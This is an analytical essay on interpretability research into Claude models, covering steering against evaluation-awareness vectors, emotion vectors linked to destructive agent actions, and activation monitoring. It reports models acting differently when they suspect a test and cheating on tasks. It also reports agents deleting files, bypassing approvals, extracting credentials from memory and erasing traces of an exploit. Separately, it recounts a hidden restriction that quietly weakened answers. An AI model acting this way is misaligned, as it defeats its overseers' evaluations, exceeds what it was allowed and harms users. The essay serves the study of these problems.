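For Opus 4.6, the researchers computed four vectors from contrasting prompts. One contrast was between an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and an AI having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of the activations in the middle layer. This was about the strongest steering that left the text normal. The residual stream carries each layer's change forward, so small changes at many layers can add up to a much larger one. As a control, they also steered with vectors unrelated to safety, such as one contrasting a train arriving at a station with a train leaving it.

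The main test was an automated audit, in which an AI investigator put the model in many different invented situations and an AI judge scored the model's conduct. Only the testing–conversation vector had a clear effect. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehavior stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers suppressed.

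Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also run this check with real users. Steering can't distinguish between these interpretations because it suppresses the check in both cases.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, and on Claude Mythos 5. The results are in each model's *System Card* (both 2026).

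| Model | Vectors tried | Strength | Vectors that clearly increased misbehavior | Effect of control vectors on misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | Much smaller |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | Modest or not significant |
| Mythos 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | Comparable or smaller |

In Mythos Preview, the increase was again mostly in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

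The result in the last row is the least convincing. In Mythos 5, the only vector with a clear effect came from contrasting an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. Suppressing it made the model more willing to accept permissions it couldn't verify and to bypass approval steps. But if an irrelevant vector can increase misbehavior by a comparable amount, some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. The controls did not consistently change how often the model mentioned tests. There is therefore better evidence that this vector affects how often the model mentions tests than that awareness of tests restrains misbehavior.

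The testing–conversation vector, the only one that worked in Opus 4.6, had effects within the noise in Mythos 5, possibly because it was applied at a tenth of the strength. It is also unclear what the vector represents. Aranguri and Bloom found that it may make a model more conversational and friendly, and Anthropic saw signs of this in its own experiments. Some of Opus 4.6's extra cooperation with harmful requests may therefore have come from friendliness rather than a failure to suspect a test.

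### How much awareness the steering removed

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. To look for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 tokens from each transcript of the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness but only reduced unspoken awareness, which remained fairly common.

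That method probably overstates how much awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test on 2% of tokens, and the errors are independent, it will flag 64% of transcripts in which the model is unaware of being tested. Still, the result makes the near-zero rate of blackmail less reassuring, because awareness of the test could still be why the model behaves well.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness: the vectors, written descriptions of the activations, and the model's own estimate when asked afterward. All three distinguished audits from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another across audit transcripts. Either some of the measures are poor, or evaluation awareness consists of several distinct things, in which case suppressing one vector leaves the rest in place. The system cards report each vector's effect separately, so they don't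 show whether suppressing several together would do more.

In a related experiment, the researchers steered a version of Mythos 5 against grader awareness, the model's recognition during training that something will grade its work. They used programming tasks where they thought the model was likely to tailor its work to the grader. The steered model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. It also received less reward. The content of its programs seemed to change much less than the way it presented them.

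So grader awareness is only one influence on these habits. When the researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became rarer even though grader awareness fell only modestly. The researchers also found no SAE latents for grader awareness. They suspect that the SAE lacks them or that their labeling method missed them, perhaps because the concept combines several simpler ones.

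### Emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering to explain misbehavior it had already seen. Early versions of Mythos Preview, when working as programming agents, sometimes took destructive actions such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times, with and without steering.

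They tried many vectors that seemed relevant and found three groups with reliable effects:

| Vectors steered toward | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

Without steering, the vectors for pleasant emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think, and the other two groups were less active. This agreement with the steering results suggests that the vectors also influence behavior at their normal activation levels.

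Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once and that unpleasant ones make it stop and consider the risks. If so, many features influence the outcome through one intermediate step, deliberation, much as latents for different harms feed into shared refusal latents in Yeo and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic did find that deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely. It didn't report steering with the amount of deliberation held fixed, which would test whether the vectors also affect behavior in other ways.

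### A feature that both encourages and prevents

In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent representing unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

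When the researchers replayed the session, the model's risky search for credentials decreased both when they turned this latent down and when they turned it up strongly. With the latent turned down, the model kept to ordinary ways of doing the task, whereas strongly turning it up led the model to call the task unsafe and often refuse to go on.

In other situations, moderately increasing a latent of this kind made the misbehavior more common, but increasing it further made the misbehavior rarer as the model refused more often. This reversal came well before the text deteriorated, so it isn't simply the breakdown in text seen at the high end of many dose curves for open models.

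Anthropic interprets this to mean that the latent represents both a risky action and the action's wrongness. On this reading, weak steering brings the action to mind, while strong steering triggers something like guilt. As evidence, the researchers note that the ten emotion vectors closest to the latent all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This evidence is modest, because the highest cosine similarity is 0.13, which means that less than 2% of the latent's squared length lies along the closest emotion vector. The ten vectors are also probably similar to one another, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

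Whatever the explanation, no single control coefficient can describe such a feature. In the situations where the effect reverses, weak and strong steering change the behavior in opposite directions. In the credentials session, steering in either direction reduced the search, so the behavior was most common somewhere near the unsteered state. The slope of behavior against steering strength could be close to zero there, and attribution would then rank the latent as unimportant even though strong steering has a large effect.

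Anthropic also found that individual features often had different causal effects at different stages of training, so a developer who finds a good feature to steer in one version of a model has to test it again in the next. A feature's effect had no clear relation to how much its activity had risen or fallen during training. The researchers had more success searching the training data for examples that rewarded the same behavior.

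### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes a rival explanation for the emotion results. The first explanation is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behavior. The rival is that the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories will partly match the representation of a situation. Steering with that vector would then affect behavior by changing how the model represents its situation.

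Peiris points out that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet steering toward either makes the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Both could lead the model to treat its situation as one that calls for care. Peiris also thinks the desperation vector in Mythos Preview tracks whether the model has a path to its goal, because the vector rose as the model kept failing at a task and fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating.

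Steering an earlier Claude model toward desperation made it cheat more without making its text sound desperate. Peiris counts the lack of a desperate tone against the idea that desperation causes the cheating. This argument is weaker than Peiris's others, because an internal state could affect what a model does without affecting its tone.

Peiris proposes deciding between the accounts by measuring the emotion vectors in two episodes that Anthropic had analyzed only with SAE latents and written descriptions of the activations. In one, the model wrote an exploit that erased its own traces. In the other, it accidentally saw the correct answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. If the emotion vectors barely change while latents for concealment are strongly active, monitoring emotion vectors would miss this kind of behavior.

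That would be well worth knowing, but it wouldn't show what drives the destructive actions, since emotions could affect those actions without affecting concealment. Finding that out requires an intervention, and the published steering results fit both accounts. As with refusal directions, adding a vector works to some degree whenever it overlaps with the direction that matters. A better test would change the representation of the situation while holding the emotion vectors at their normal values, then do the reverse. Peiris acknowledges that finding the right representation would take experiments of this kind.

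### Steering as a test and as a safeguard

All these experiments used steering as a test, and steering can be useful for that even if it only partly changes the behavior. Suppose an agent takes a destructive action in one of every 1,000 sessions, and steering along some vector halves that rate while vectors used as controls don't change it. This result would show that the vector influences the behavior. If steering damages some of the text, no user is affected, and the researcher can lower the strength or discard the run.

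The same steering would be inadequate as a standing safeguard. In a product with a million sessions a day, it would still let through 500 destructive actions daily. Any damage from the steering would affect every user, and the developer would have to know that the vector doesn't reverse its effect in some situations, as the latent for risky code can.

Anthropic has briefly mentioned steering as a possible part of a safeguard in a released product. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, came out in June 2026 with a restriction on requests to help develop large language models. The model would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without the user knowing. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as methods. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set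 of added or selected weights. It is unclear from the wording whether the launched product used steering vectors.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or notify the user that it won't. Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Gizmodo). It revised the system card within two days of the launch. A classifier now detects these requests. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers them and the user gets a notice.

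Anthropic dropped the hidden restriction because it was secret, so its removal isn't evidence that steering failed. Success wouldn't have shown that steering can make a model behave safely either, because the restriction was meant to make the model less capable, which steering often does by accident. According to Anthropic, early prototypes had the side effect of causing repeated reasoning failures in which the model appeared distressed, but the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

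Anthropic also reads its models' activations without changing them. During the later training of Mythos Preview, researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which latents for concepts such as deception or unsafe behavior were unusually active. They grouped the flagged transcripts, removed innocent cases such as fiction, and examined the most worrying ones by hand. In one, the model couldn't finish a task with its tools, so it opened another program to run commands it wasn't supposed to run. The researchers sometimes corrected training problems they found this way.

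Monitoring requires less of a feature than steering does. The feature only has to be active when the misbehavior occurs, so it can be useful even if hundreds of other features control the behavior. Monitoring can still miss things, as the absence of latents for grader awareness shows.

### What outsiders can check

These results come from one developer's studies of its own models. Outsiders can't recompute the vectors, try other strengths or add controls. Much of the work used early versions that differ from the released ones, and other Claude models often served as investigator or judge. The system cards describe many effects in words such as "moderate" and show their sizes only in charts.

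Evaluation awareness has meanwhile become a more pressing issue. Anthropic reported that it had risen in Claude Sonnet 5 but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator with interpretability tools found cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

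In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The objection is sound, because the 43% figure is based on a judge's reading of the activations, not on an intervention.

Outsiders can at least change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. The line may also reduce cheating by hinting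 that the model should behave well, not only by making it aware of a test. Separating these effects would require keeping the line in the prompt while suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test, which only Anthropic can do.
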